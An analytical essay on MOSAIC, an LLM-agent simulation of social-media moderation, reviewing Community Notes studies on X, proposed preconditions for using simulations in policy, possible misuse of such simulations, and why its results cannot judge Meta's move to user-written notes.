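Much of the delay in adding a Community Note comes after somebody has spotted that a post is misleading. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. In 99.4% of cases, a user posted a fact-checking reply before anyone created the official note. A platform might therefore gain more from acting on these early replies than from recruiting more note writers. A simulation could usefully explore that idea, provided its agents reply as quickly and as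 often as real users do.

Contributors are more likely to write negative notes on political opponents' posts and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful, according to research reviewed in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The same review cites evidence that authors often retract posts after a note appears. But being corrected doesn't seem to make users post less misleading content later, according to a newer study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). Cooperative LLM agents might misrepresent both behaviors by rating notes too fairly and learning too readily from corrections.

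### Conditions for using simulations in policy

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) call for firm rules before any simulation informs a public decision. They worry that a simulation may be wrong, and that an accurate one may be dangerous. They point out that nobody can check a forecast about a policy that never comes into force, and they compare an untested simulation to a "Magic 8 Ball", the toy that answers questions at random.

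This problem is less severe for content moderation than for most of public policy. Platforms change their rules often, and researchers can measure the results, as the studies of X show. Someone could run MOSAIC with X's rules and check whether it reproduces the reductions in reposts that Slaughter and colleagues measured. Success would justify more trust in MOSAIC without proving that it could predict the effects of an untried rule, but failure would be a good reason not to use it for such predictions.

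Luo and colleagues set three conditions:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. LLMs tend to stereotype such groups, and an official report can make the stereotype look like a finding.
- Researchers should not simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to contest the interpretation.
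- Somebody must be accountable. The record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

The first condition is relevant here because GPT-4 wrote less formally for Black readers in Gabriel's MisinfoEval. The second fits her call for "community-grounded" AI, though it would be hard to meet in full for a network that represents the general public. The third seems the most important for platforms, because a company that tests its own rules on its own simulated users has an interest in finding that the cheapest rule works. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation and how others have used it.

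Gabriel and colleagues have warned that AI could tailor propaganda to its readers, and MOSAIC could be misused too. Propagandists could use it to test which false stories spread best, in the same way that others would use it to test corrections. For now its agents are probably too wary of false news for this to help much, but making them more realistic would make MOSAIC more useful for both purposes.

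Policymakers could also use simulations to explore possibilities rather than to make forecasts. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets policymakers step into a simulated situation, change something and compare how events unfold. This can reveal a possibility nobody has considered, and people can then look for real evidence about it. MOSAIC's results on community checking are good enough for that purpose.

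### What the results mean for Meta's decision

In MOSAIC, Gabriel and her co-authors recommend testing moderation rules in simulation before deploying them. Others might be tempted to go further and read the results as a judgement on Meta's switch to user-written notes, or as support for the Oversight Board's view that Meta should use both notes and fact-checking.

The experiment can't support either reading. Meta's fact-checkers were human professionals whose verdicts led to warning labels, whereas MOSAIC's third-party checker is an LLM that deletes posts. The zero score for Claude's checker was a failure of one model at one confidence threshold and is not evidence about professional journalists. MOSAIC's two main conditions also differ in who does the checking and in what happens to a false post, so even a clear win for notes would not show which difference caused it. A closer test of Meta's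 choice would attach the same kind of label in both conditions and give the third-party checker real verdicts from human professionals, with the same delays as in practice.
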